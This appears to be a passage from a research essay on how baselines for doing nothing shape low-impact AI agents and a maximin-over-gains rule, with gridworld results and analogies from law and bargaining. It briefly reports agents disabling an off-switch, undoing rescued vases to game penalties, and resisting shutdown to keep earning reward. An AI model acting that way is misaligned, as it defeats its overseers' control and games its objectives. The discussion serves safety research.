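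AIs deployed one after another raise a further difficulty. Suppose one AI is already running when someone builds another that irreversibly commits the world to a narrow goal. If the first AI were off from that moment, the narrow goal would succeed, so the critic argues that the first AI would have to protect the commitment or shut down, even if it had the power to reverse it. Turner accepted that a group of AIs can do harm together even if each is non-obstructive by itself. A margin adds to the danger because small losses can build up, as with the allowance for small losses described earlier. If 35 AIs in turn each reduced a goal's remaining value by 2%, the goal would lose about half its original value.

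## What counts as doing nothing

An agent whose default is to do nothing needs to know when the inaction begins. It could compare the world with how it was when the agent was switched on, how it would be if the agent had never acted, or how it would be if the agent stopped now. In some settings doing nothing is dangerous, so a policy that already works is a better default.

### Four candidates

Let s₀ be the state of the world when the agent starts and sₜ the state after *t* steps. Let Nᵏ(s) be the state that results if the agent does nothing for *k* steps from state *s*, and Wᵏ(s) the state if it instead follows a working policy *W*, such as keeping a car on the road.

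| Default | State to compare with sₜ | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | A fixed state |
| Never acted | Nᵗ(s₀) | The result of a policy, followed from the start |
| Stepwise inaction | N(sₜ₋₁) | The result of a policy, restarted at every step |
| Working policy | Wᵗ(s₀) | The result of a policy, followed from the start |

An impact penalty compares sₜ with one of these states, whereas maximin over gains needs a value for the default under each hypothesis. The hypotheses here assign values to whole courses of events. A policy produces a course of events, so doing nothing from the start, stopping now and following *W* all have values. The starting state has none until someone specifies what comes after it. The obvious choice is that the world stays frozen at s₀. The agent usually can't freeze the world, so this default is not one of its options, and the proof that the agent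 never does worse than the default no longer applies.

Similarly, the outcome when an agent does nothing can differ from the outcome if it had never been there. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an AI that is switched on by a signal sent along a wire. Their default is the probability distribution over worlds given that something blocks the signal. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent can affect its surroundings just by being present. For example, a night porter might stop checking the doors because a security robot is in the building. The robot can't choose to be absent, so it may be unable to match Armstrong and Levinstein's default either.

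*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* models how the world would change without the agent, including what people would go on to do. In its example, the state of the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid, and people gradually move it towards a square they like. Staying at the starting position for ever would be worth 4.1, and people's improvements add 3.7, so the expected value with no agent is about 7.8. An agent that achieved 6 would therefore do better than staying at the starting position but leave people worse off than if they had never deployed it. These figures are averages over all the reward functions the designer thinks possible, whereas maximin over gains would need a separate figure for each function.

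### Preventing changes the agent did not cause

A starting-state default treats every later change as a departure, whoever causes it. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent with an unrelated task passes a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry customer. If the agent leaves the belt alone, the customer eats the sushi and the starting state can't be restored, so the agent has a reason to take the dish away.

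Maximin over gains can do the same. Suppose an uneaten dish is worth 1 under hypothesis 1 and the customer's meal is worth 5 under hypothesis 2.

| Action | Values | Gains over the frozen starting state | Gains over never acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi | 0, 5 | −1, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Take the sushi | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −5 |

The agent takes the sushi if the default is the starting state, because the customer's meal then counts as a loss under hypothesis 1, but it leaves the sushi alone if the default is never acting.

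In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) formally define an agent as having an incentive to interfere if the default policy is not optimal when the task reward is removed and only the side-effects term remains. They tested a method that rewards an agent for remaining able to carry out random future tasks. Without a default, the agent took the sushi every time, since some future tasks might need it. It stopped interfering when they changed the reward to give full credit if the agent could do each future task at least as quickly as an agent that had done nothing so far. In a version that used neural networks, the change cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. It did not affect the number of side effects in the other test environments.

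By this definition, maximin over gains interferes, because it can choose B over Stay in the running example without any task reward. But when the default is available, the rule departs from it only for an option at least as good under every hypothesis, so it poses little risk to a customer whose interests are among the listed hypotheses.

### Undoing good work

Measuring from a world in which the agent never acted removes the incentive to take the sushi but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' environments, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the default, and the agent is penalized for as long as the vase survives. Its best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward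 and put the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

Maximin over gains counts benefits, so it does not generally favor undoing them. It favors undoing finished work when one hypothesis ranks that work below the default. Suppose a robot has rescued a vase that someone threw away. Under hypothesis 1 the vase is worth 8, and under hypothesis 2 it is rubbish and storing it has a value of −1. Compared with never having acted, keeping the vase gains 8 under hypothesis 1 and loses 1 under hypothesis 2, while putting it back gains 0 under both, so the robot puts it back. Compared with stopping now, keeping the vase gains 0 under both, while putting it back loses 8 under hypothesis 1, so the robot keeps it.

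The robot would not have rescued the vase if it had used the never-acted default all along. But it might have been following a different rule at the time, or its list might not yet have included hypothesis 2. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency* that reversing an old change can do serious harm if people have since made decisions that rely on it.

### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues compared three of the defaults in small grids. Each agent learned by trial and error for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. They scored behaviour with a measure the agent couldn't see, on which 1 was the intended behaviour and 0 the undesirable one. The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

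| Default | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi | Passes | Passes |
| Never acted | Passes | Puts the vase back | Passes |
| Stepwise inaction | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, so the penalties caused these failures. The researchers tried eight penalty strengths for each agent and reported the one with the best hidden score. The failures are therefore convincing, because they occurred at every strength tried. But the successes look better than they would in practice, where a designer could not use the hidden score to choose a strength.

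Two exceptions show that the default isn't the only cause. A penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the starting state did not lead it to take the sushi, because that state was out of reach whatever the agent did and the penalty was always at its maximum. When the penalty covered only irreversible losses, the agent left the rescued vase alone, because lifting a vase is reversible and so there was no penalty to offset.

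Turner and colleagues found much the same when they changed only the default in attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in what an agent can achieve. The agent blocked a pallet that was already on its way to someone when the default was the starting state, and it put the vase back when the default was never having acted. It did neither with the stepwise default. Turner and colleagues link the starting-state default to the assumption that the world already suits people when the agent starts, the never-acted default to the assumption that the world will come to suit them if the agent leaves it alone, and the stepwise default to the assumption that people keep adjusting the world in response to the agent's actions.

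### Harm already in motion

The stepwise default's main weakness is that it can miss delayed effects, which is why Turner and colleagues' trial-and-error agent disabled its off-switch. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is falling but intact, and it will break even if the agent does nothing more. The default at that point therefore includes the breakage, and the agent receives no penalty for it.

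The usual fix is to simulate several more steps of doing nothing after each choice. The vase breaks in only one of the simulations, so the agent is penalized when it lets go. Turner and colleagues' planning agents used this fix but compared the two futures at a single later moment, so they missed anything that happened after that moment. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 method compares the futures at every later step, giving less weight to distant ones.

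Lindner and colleagues object to a simulation in which the agent acts once and then does nothing. An agent considering a jump, for example, would have to assume that it won't prepare to land. Maximin over gains avoids this problem if each option is a whole plan.

Looking ahead also fails in a case from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because in the simulation it does nothing afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default. Closing the door would not cancel the earlier penalty, so the agent leaves it open.

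Maximin over gains would count saving the vase as a gain, but it can still lead to a bad choice. Suppose that under hypothesis 1 only the errand matters, and it is worth 3, or 2 if the agent loses time by closing the door. Under hypothesis 2 the errand is worth 4 and an intact vase is worth 8. If the agent had never acted, the value would be 0 under hypothesis 1 and 8 under hypothesis 2. Once the agent is outside, it has three options.

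| Option | Values | Gains over never acting | Gains over stopping now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, door open | 0, 0 | 0, −8 | 0, 0 |
| Go on, door open | 3, 4 | 3, −4 | 3, 4 |
| Close the door, then go on | 2, 12 | 2, 4 | 2, 12 |

If the default is never acting, the agent closes the door, because the smallest gain from closing it is 2, compared with −4 from leaving it open. If the default is stopping now, the agent leaves the door open, because the smallest gain from doing so is 3, compared with 2 from closing it. The values are the same in both cases. Moving the zero under hypothesis 2 from 8 to 0 makes losing the vase count as a modest gain, so the small delay under hypothesis 1 determines the choice.

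The stepwise agent also fails to follow its own plan. Before it opens the door, stopping now and never acting are the same thing, so it plans to close the door behind it. After opening the door, it changes its mind and, under hypothesis 2, ends up 4 lower than if it had stayed at home. An agent that foresaw this would stay at home, even though there is a plan that gains under both hypotheses.

Krakovna and colleagues conclude in the 2020 paper that the default policy should run from the beginning. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for a limited period and measures outcomes against what would happen if it did nothing throughout that period. If the period covered the whole errand, the agent would close the door and would have no reason to reverse changes from years ago. Harm that appears after the period ends would still not be counted.

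The stepwise approach remains popular. Tong and colleagues used it in their work on agents that rescue others, partly because it guarantees that inaction carries no penalty. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a more specific version for insuring AI agents that act through software. A contract gives each risky action its own safe default. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for paying an invoice is drafting the payment for approval. The agent pays a charge equal to the extra risk of the action over its default, assuming the same policy follows either one. The contract fixes the defaults in advance so that the operator can't see the charge first and then pick the default that makes it smallest.

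Chen also gives the agent a limited budget for these charges. The agent can take an action only if a cautious estimate of its charge fits within the remaining budget, which stops small risks from building up unnoticed. But the scheme gives no credit for reducing risk, so it would not give the agent a reason to close the door. The paper consists of definitions and proofs, and Chen acknowledges that the charge depends on the choice of default and of the policy that follows.

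### When undoing is desirable

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both reverse something the agent did. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two by the role each effect plays in the task. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should close it again. Saving the vase was the purpose of the task, so the agent should not put it back on the belt. A never-acted default encourages the agent to undo both effects, and a stepwise default encourages it to undo neither.

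Krakovna and colleagues (2020) propose keeping the never-acted default and using the task reward to protect the result. The designer would reward the agent for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of once for lifting it. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage. Second, many tasks have no final state to reward. Third, an agent that receives reward for as long as it runs has a reason to resist being switched off.

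They suggest using a causal model of the task instead. If the designer knows which later events result from reaching the goal, the agent can leave those events alone and undo everything else. The method needs a goal state and a reliable causal model, and they leave tasks without a clear goal as an open problem.

Under maximin over gains, the distinction between a task's intended result and its side effects has to come from the value hypotheses. If an intact vase is valuable under all of them, the agent has no reason to break it. If they disagree about the value of the intended result, the fact that it was intended is evidence about which hypotheses are plausible, and the agent should use that evidence before it applies the rule.

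### When inaction is unsafe

Lindner and colleagues argue that a default should be a safe policy, and that doing nothing often isn't safe. If an agent driving a car on a motorway does nothing, the car will probably crash. The problem is worst for the stepwise default, where we imagine the agent letting go at every moment. The never-acted default has the same problem if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving.

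When doing nothing would crash a car, an agent penalized for any departure from that default has a reason to let it crash. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, warn that such an agent may decide that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent penalized only for damage beyond the default could spill coffee all over the car without a penalty, since the crash would have spilt it anyway.

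Maximin over gains doesn't lead the agent towards the crash, but a crash is a poor zero point for this rule too. Suppose punctuality matters under hypothesis 1 and other people's safety matters under hypothesis 2.

| Option | Values | Gains over crashing | Gains over careful driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | −20, −1,000 | 0, 0 | −25, −1,000 |
| Drive fast | 10, −10 | 30, 990 | 5, −10 |
| Drive carefully | 5, 0 | 25, 1,000 | 0, 0 |

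When the agent measures gains from the crash, it drives fast. Both ways of driving are far better than a crash under hypothesis 2, so the smallest gains are those under hypothesis 1. With a disastrous default, the choice therefore depends on the hypothesis under which the disaster matters least. If careful driving is the default, the agent drives carefully.

Lindner and colleagues say that experts could design a working policy, but that this takes time and is not always feasible. Krakovna and colleagues mention following the road as a better default for the car, but add that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* reviews some general-purpose substitutes, including always handing the decision to a human and acting at random. Random action makes little difference in a large open world but could be ruinous where a few wrong moves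 do great damage. The paper also notes that a reference policy may be rather good, in which case falling short of it need not mean harm.

Researchers also disagree about what the default is for. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) use it to represent what would happen anyway, good or bad, so that the agent is not held responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. Lindner and colleagues want it to be a safe fallback. Maximin over gains also uses the default as a fallback, because the agent returns to it whenever it can't find an improvement. Doing nothing may serve both purposes for a cleaning robot, but not for a driver.

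### Worlds that are sensitive to small changes

Inaction-based penalties can also make an agent passive. In many nonlinear systems, such as the weather, a tiny disturbance grows until the later state is completely different. Lindner and colleagues point out that almost any action in such a system leads to a state far from the one inaction would have produced, so the agent incurs a large penalty for acting at all.

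Lowering the weight on the penalty, λ, may not help. Suppose any movement changes the weather enough to add 5 to the penalty, and breaking a vase adds 1 more. The task is worth 4 if the agent goes round the vase and 5 if it saves time by breaking the vase. The agent scores 4 − 5λ for going round, 5 − 6λ for breaking the vase and 0 for staying still. Breaking the vase is better than going round whenever λ is below 1, and acting is worthwhile only when λ is below 5/6. So whatever the value of λ, the agent either stays still or breaks the vase.

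The problem gets worse as agents become better at prediction, because they can foresee more of these irrelevant changes. A coarser description of the world leaves out some of them, but small actions can also affect large-scale features such as the weather. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the penalty has to distinguish harmful changes from neutral ones, so that the agent doesn't treat an ordinary change in the weather like a hurricane.

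In maximin over gains, the hypotheses about value determine which changes count. Suppose moving across a room changes next month's weather but makes good and bad weather no more or less likely. Under every hypothesis in which only the quality of the weather matters, moving has the same expected value as staying put, so the gain is zero.

### Matching random events

When chance is involved, doing nothing can lead to different outcomes. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent in a room with a vase. One time in ten, a person comes in and knocks the vase over. The agent shouldn't stop the person, and it shouldn't break the vase the other nine times. To check whether the agent meets both conditions, we have to decide which outcome of acting to compare with which outcome of doing nothing.

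Suppose the vase is worth 10 and there are two policies. One does nothing, and the other keeps the person out but randomly breaks the vase one time in ten. The table shows each policy's average loss compared with doing nothing, counting only cases where the vase is intact under the default but not under the policy.

| Policy | Same random events | Independent random events | Average values only |
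|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Keep the person out, break one vase in ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

If random events are independent between runs, even doing nothing appears to cause a loss, because the person may come in during one run and not the other. If outcomes are averaged, both policies leave the vase intact 90% of the time and look equally harmless. Only a comparison that uses the same random events in both runs distinguishes the policies. Krakovna and colleagues favour that comparison, but say it is unclear how to make it outside a simulator, where nobody can replay the same events.

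Wainwright and Eckersley compare whole distributions in SafeLife, a grid game in which patterns of cells grow and die. Some levels contain spawners, which create new cells at random. To score an agent, the researchers let the game run for 1,000 steps after the agent finishes, and run another copy for the same length of time without the agent. They calculate how often each type of cell occupies each position in each run, then measure how far cells would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Even two runs without an agent differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells, so small effects on those cells are hard to detect.

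They used this measure only for testing. In training, they used a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. Where there were spawners, the penalty made the agents perform much worse, and they tended to destroy the spawners to stop new cells from appearing. This increased the agents' effect on the random patterns.

Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities to remedy passivity, since disturbances that would have happened anyway then average out. As the table shows, however, this also lets the agent replace other people's accidents with its own.

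Maximin over gains compares expected values, and the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, so its choice doesn't depend on how we match random events under an option with those under the default. Matching matters when a rule counts losses separately from gains, as one-sided impact penalties and many definitions of harm do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures the harm of a decision by how much better things would have gone under a default decision, with a minimum of zero. Suppose a treatment and the default each cure half of patients. We can't tell from these rates whether they cure the same half. The treatment harms nobody if they do, but if they cure opposite halves, it harms every patient whom the default would have cured.

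*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools over many steps, compares interventions by starting each one from a saved copy of the same situation, so they all share the same history. Chance events after that point can still differ, so a tester would also need to fix those, or run each intervention many times and compare only the averages.

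## How the choice of default carries a judgment about values

Few people would object to careful driving as the default for a car. Other defaults are more controversial, because the agent's choice can depend on which one it uses. The argument that choosing a default is itself a judgment about values has four steps:

1. The value hypotheses determine how options compare under each hypothesis, but not how a value under one hypothesis compares with a value under another.
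2. Maximin needs that comparison. A default supplies it by counting as zero under every hypothesis.
3. Different defaults supply different comparisons, which can lead to different choices.
4. So whoever picks the default partly settles a question about values that the hypotheses left open.

Some theories have a meaningful zero, such as the point at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If every hypothesis had such a zero, and the zeros all meant the same thing, the agent could apply ordinary maximin without a default. But a theory that only measures how much better one action is than another has no such zero, and neither does a reward function learned from comparisons.

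In the running example, the default affects the choice only through its value under hypothesis 2 minus its value under hypothesis 1.

| Default | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Difference | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 45 | 15 | A |
| B | 14 | 53 | 39 | B |
| Stay | 10 | 50 | 40 | B |
| C | 12 | 56 | 44 | C |

As with the earlier shifts, A wins below 31, B between 31 and 41, and C above 41. An imaginary default worth 0 under hypothesis 1 and 40 under hypothesis 2 would lead to the same choice as Stay, although it is 10 worse under both. Making Stay the default amounts to treating 10 under hypothesis 1 and 50 under hypothesis 2 as the same level, and neither hypothesis gives a reason to do that.

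### Any undominated option can win

An option is undominated if no other option beats it under every hypothesis. If the agent can choose only single options, making any undominated option the default ensures that it wins or ties for first.

To prove this, let *d* be undominated and make it the default. Its gain is zero under every hypothesis, so its smallest gain is zero. Any other option fails to beat *d* under at least one hypothesis, so its smallest gain is zero or less. Therefore, no option has a larger smallest gain than *d*.

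With A as the default, the other three options all score at least 16 below it under hypothesis 1. With B as the default, C scores 2 below it under hypothesis 1, and A scores 8 below it under hypothesis 2. With C as the default, A scores 11 below it and B scores 3 below it, both under hypothesis 2. Stay is the only dominated option, and it is not chosen even when it is the default.

Someone who wants a particular undominated option therefore only has to get it accepted as the default. The rule still excludes defaults like Stay, but by itself it is not enough to decide among A, B and C.

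Allowing lotteries reduces the number of options that the agent would keep as the default. If B is the default, a lottery with a 5/29 chance of A and a 24/29 chance of C gains about 1.1 under both hypotheses, so the agent leaves B. The agent would still keep A or C as the default, because each is the best option under some weighting of the hypotheses.

People can behave similarly. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among those with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service. Bostrom and Ord present this as evidence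 of a strong status quo bias, though differences in taste might explain part of it.

### Small losses as vetoes

Suppose hypothesis 1 counts the suffering of farm animals and hypothesis 2 counts only people's interests. Closing a country's factory farms gains 990 under hypothesis 1 and loses 1 under hypothesis 2, so an agent choosing by the worst case keeps the farms if they are part of the default. The agent also won't open farms in a country that has none by default, because that would lose 990 under hypothesis 1. Whether the animals suffer therefore depends on which default the agent starts from.

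This is worst when the status quo is terrible under one hypothesis. Almost any change would then be a great improvement under that hypothesis, but a small loss under any other hypothesis is enough to rule the change out.

Whether the loss is small compared with the gain depends on the units. If we divide every value under hypothesis 1 by 1,000, the gain is 0.99 and the loss is still 1. Without a common unit, we can't say that the agent gave up a large gain to avoid a small loss.

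A weaker comparison needs no common unit. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) suggest comparing a decision's importance under a theory with that of a typical decision under the same theory. If 990 is a hundred times the usual stake under hypothesis 1, and 1 is a hundredth of the usual stake under hypothesis 2, the veto looks unreasonable. But this comparison still requires someone to decide what counts as a typical decision.

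### Unanimity and compensation

A group that requires unanimous agreement gives each member a similar veto. The best-known defence of unanimity is in Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent*, a study of how rational individuals would choose a constitution. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that if reaching decisions took no time or effort, a rational person would always want unanimity, because any other rule lets some people make decisions that leave the rest worse off.

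They answer the worry about small vetoes with compensation. In their example, smoke from a factory damages nearby homes. The group could tax the homeowners to pay for equipment that removes the smoke. If the smoke does more damage than the equipment costs, everyone can agree to some version of this arrangement.

An agent can't transfer a gain under one value hypothesis to another, but it can judge several changes together, so that a gain from one change makes up for a loss from another under the same hypothesis, as in the earlier pair of decisions.

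Compensation still depends on the default. Suppose the smoke does damage worth 10 to the homeowners, and the equipment to prevent it costs 6. If the default is smoke, the homeowners have to pay for the equipment. If the default is clean air, the factory needs their consent to pollute, so it buys the equipment. If the homeowners can afford only 5, the smoke continues when smoke is the default and stops when clean air is.

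Buchanan and Tullock don't recommend unanimity for every decision, because negotiating until everyone agrees can leave people worse off than occasionally losing a vote. People choosing a constitution don't know which side of future disputes they will be on, so they might all agree in advance to decide some matters by majority rule. An agent that expects to make many decisions could reason similarly and accept some losses under each hypothesis in return for larger gains overall. But it would need a common unit to compare those losses and gains, and it may have adopted the worst-case rule to avoid needing one.

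The foreword to *The Calculus of Consent* mentions early reviewers who thought the book's emphasis on unanimity would preserve the status quo. It replies that the book inspired many studies of alternatives to ordinary majority rule. That is a good answer to the charge that the book discouraged reform, but it doesn't show that a unanimity rule is neutral between keeping and changing existing arrangements.

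The economist Murray Rothbard made a harsher objection, according to the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*. He thought the distinction between choosing a constitution and making particular decisions let governments claim unanimous consent for policies that plainly benefit some people at others' expense. Rae (1975) argues that people can't escape being subject to others' authority, and that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible. If one person has a right to stop a change and another has a right to stop the status quo from continuing, they can't both get their way. A group that can't agree still ends up with some outcome, which under the unanimity rule is the default.

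### Status quo neutrality

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised a similar habit in American constitutional law, which he called status quo neutrality. Bennett explains in *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes* (1994), a review of Sunstein's book *The Partial Constitution*, that judges with this habit take the existing distribution of property, income, legal rights and preferences as the baseline, then regard departing from it as partisan and respecting it as neutral. Sunstein thought the existing distribution needed justification as much as any reform did.

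Sunstein argued mainly that the law had created the supposedly neutral baseline. Property rights exist because governments define and enforce them. When the owner of a broadcasting station refuses to transmit someone's views, property law supports the refusal, so Sunstein denied that leaving the media alone left speech unregulated. *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* examines the history behind this argument, which it summarizes as the claim that judges in the early twentieth century saw the common law as part of nature and used government inaction as the baseline for deciding whether laws were constitutional.

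Maximin over gains starts from a default, Stay, that is 20 below the best option under hypothesis 1 and only 6 below it under hypothesis 2. Even so, the rule can also look neutral, because it gives no hypothesis a larger weight and protects against losses from Stay under both.

Bennett raises two problems for Sunstein that also apply to anyone who wants to do without a default. First, Sunstein never makes clear what counts as a good enough reason. Second, he relies on the status quo himself. He defends private property because it gives people stable expectations and some independence from the state, and he supports extensive regulation of broadcasting but only mild regulation of newspapers, much as existing law did. Bennett adds that if officials had to justify property rights in every decision, people would lose the stability that partly justifies those rights. So an agent may have a good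 reason to respect the status quo as a whole, even when it can't find a reason for each part.

### Defaults that move

An agent also has to decide whether to update its default as the world changes. Suppose only the size of a forest matters under hypothesis 1 and only money matters under hypothesis 2. The forest starts at 100 units. Each year a fire destroys 10 units, and the agent can replant them for 1 unit of money.

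If the default is the state of the world just after the latest fire, replanting gains 10 under hypothesis 1 and loses 1 under hypothesis 2, so the agent doesn't replant. After five years, half the forest is gone, but the agent has never chosen an option with a negative gain. If the default is the original state, not replanting after the first fire loses 10 under hypothesis 1, while replanting loses only 1 under hypothesis 2. The agent therefore replants in each of the five years and ends with the whole forest and 5 units less money.

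Updating the default can also make a new loss acceptable. A mining plan that would earn 20 and keep the forest at 75 fails against the original state, because it loses 25 under hypothesis 1. After three fires without replanting, the forest is at 70, and the same plan gains 5 and 20 against the updated default. Ecologists call this problem a shifting baseline. The series of AIs that each reduced a goal's remaining value by 2% had a similar effect.

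Never updating the default is also risky, because the agent may undo old changes that people now rely on. A reasonable compromise is to update the default after a change that people have accepted, but not after damage that nobody chose.

#### Making the default worse on purpose

People who know that an agent will measure gains from the status quo have a reason to change the status quo first. Suppose an official who believes hypothesis 1 wants A. When Stay is worth 10 under hypothesis 1 and 50 under hypothesis 2, the agent chooses B. If the official delays some maintenance and Stay falls to 40 under hypothesis 2, A gains 20 and 5, B gains 4 and 13, and the agent chooses A. Under hypothesis 2, A is worth 45, which is less than the 50 Stay was worth before the delay.

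An official who believes hypothesis 2 and wants C has an easier task. Lowering Stay's value from 10 to 8.5 under hypothesis 1 is enough to put C ahead of B, because C's smallest gain is then 3.5 and B's is 3.

Negotiators have the same incentive. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 under Kalai's equal-gains solution, and each would get 20 if the talks failed. They get 50 each. Now suppose the first party can reduce the other's fallback to 0 by lowering its own to 15. Each party then gains 42.5 over its fallback, so the first gets 57.5 instead of 50 and the second gets 42.5, even though neither fallback ever happens.

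One protection is to define the default before anyone can influence it, as Chen's insurance contracts for AI agents do. Another is to use the state of the world at a date before people knew it would matter. Both prevent manipulation, but they don't make the original default fair.

### Disagreement points for moral theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation. They use a version of Nash's solution in which the agent's credence in each theory determines its influence. If *pᵢ* is the credence in theory *i*, *uᵢ(x)* is the value of option *x* under it, and *dᵢ* is the value of the disagreement point, the agent maximises

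∏ᵢ [uᵢ(x) − dᵢ]^pᵢ

among options and lotteries that are at least as good as the disagreement point under every theory. This avoids the need for a common unit. But moral theories don't literally negotiate, so there may be no fact about what would happen if their talks failed.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for the default. One is the lowest value under each theory, either among all available options or only among undominated ones. Another, which they call the random dictator point, is a lottery that selects the best option under each theory with probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory. They also consider doing nothing and the best option on non-moral grounds.

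Applied to the running example with equal credences and lotteries allowed, every one of these disagreement points leads to a mixture of A and C, but the proportions differ:

| Disagreement point | Values | Chance of A |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10, 50 | 22% |
| Lowest values among all options | 10, 45 | 44% |
| Lowest values among undominated options | 12, 45 | 50% |
| Random dictator | 21, 50.5 | 50% |

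When the random dictator point is the disagreement point, no option or lottery improves on it under both hypotheses, so the agent tosses a coin between A and C.

Using the lowest value among all options again lets an option that nobody would choose change the decision. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a grant-maker is unsure whether to count all sentient animals or only humans. Cash transfers to poor communities are worth 10 under both theories, a campaign for veganism is worth 20 under the first and 0 under the second, and a project to eradicate a disease is worth 15 and 9. The lowest values are 10 and 0, so the disease project gains 5 and 9, and maximin over gains selects it. Now suppose someone applies to fund migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals, worth −50 and 0. The lowest value under the first theory drops to −50. The disease project then gains 65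 and 9, cash transfers gain 60 and 10, and the grant-maker chooses cash transfers. The Nash solution with equal credences also switches from the disease project to cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give this kind of problem as a reason to count only undominated options when finding the lowest values.

The disagreement point can also make the agent certain to choose the option that an unlikely theory favours. Suppose the agent has 99% credence in theory 1 and 1% in theory 2. Option X is worth 1 under theory 1 and 0 under theory 2, and option Y is worth 0 under theory 1 and 1 under theory 2. If the disagreement point is zero under both theories, the Nash solution gives X a 99% chance. If it is −200 under theory 1 and 0 under theory 2, the agent chooses Y for certain. Both options are then about 200 better than disagreement under theory 1, so choosing Y gives up only about half a per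 cent of that gain, whereas choosing X gives up the whole gain under theory 2. The crash was a poor default for the car for the same reason.

In the 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to a form of expected-value maximisation. In the published version, they call the comparison an open question. They don't find a uniquely compelling disagreement point in either version.

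### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord offer a test for whether a preference for the status quo is a bias. Under the test, people who think that both increasing and decreasing some quantity would be bad should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Most possible levels aren't better than those just above and below them, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to people who oppose a medically safe way of raising human intelligence but would also oppose lowering it.

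An agent that uses maximin over gains often fails this test. Suppose the best carbon tax is 60 per tonne under hypothesis 1 and 20 under hypothesis 2, and under each hypothesis, value falls by 1 for each unit the tax is above or below the best level.

| Current tax (default) | Tax the agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Below 20 | 20 |
| From 20 to 60 | The current tax |
| Above 60 | 60 |

If the current tax is 40, the agent rejects both an increase and a decrease because the hypotheses disagree about which direction is better. They would disagree in the same way at 25 or 55, so the disagreement doesn't support 40 in particular. Outside the disputed range, both hypotheses favour moving in the same direction, so the rule doesn't have this problem.

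#### Two meanings of the status quo

Bostrom and Ord's second test starts with a poison in the water supply that will slightly damage everyone's brain. Nobody can remove it, but a safe treatment would permanently raise intelligence just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would presumably accept the treatment. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level unless someone intervenes. It would seem absurd to add more poison to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had raised their intelligence without having been poisoned, which suggests that they should have been willing to accept the treatment even without the poison.

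In this test, "status quo" can mean the present level of intelligence or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. Suppose more intelligence is better under hypothesis 1 and worse under hypothesis 2. If the default is the original level, the agent accepts the treatment and later adds poison to the water. If the default is what happens without intervention, the agent refuses the treatment, but lets intelligence rise if someone else has already provided the treatment. Neither default leads the agent both to accept the treatment and to let intelligence rise, which is what Bostrom and Ord think people should do. Their answer requires the judgment that more intelligence is better, and a default can't replace that judgment.

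Bostrom and Ord don't think preferring the status quo is always a mistake. Making everyone four inches taller, for example, might bring no benefit and would mean redesigning clothes, buildings and vehicles. Their test is also meant for quantities that can go up or down, so it is harder to apply to a choice such as whether to build a hospital or a school.

### Defaults in definitions of harm

Researchers who define harm need a default too, because harming someone usually means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action. As in the definition described earlier, harm is the average shortfall from the default, with improvements counted as zero and the same random events in both cases. Benefit is the corresponding average for improvements. Richens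 and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility minus the default's equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. The choice of default therefore doesn't affect what an agent does if it weighs harm and benefit equally, but it matters when the agent gives harm more weight.

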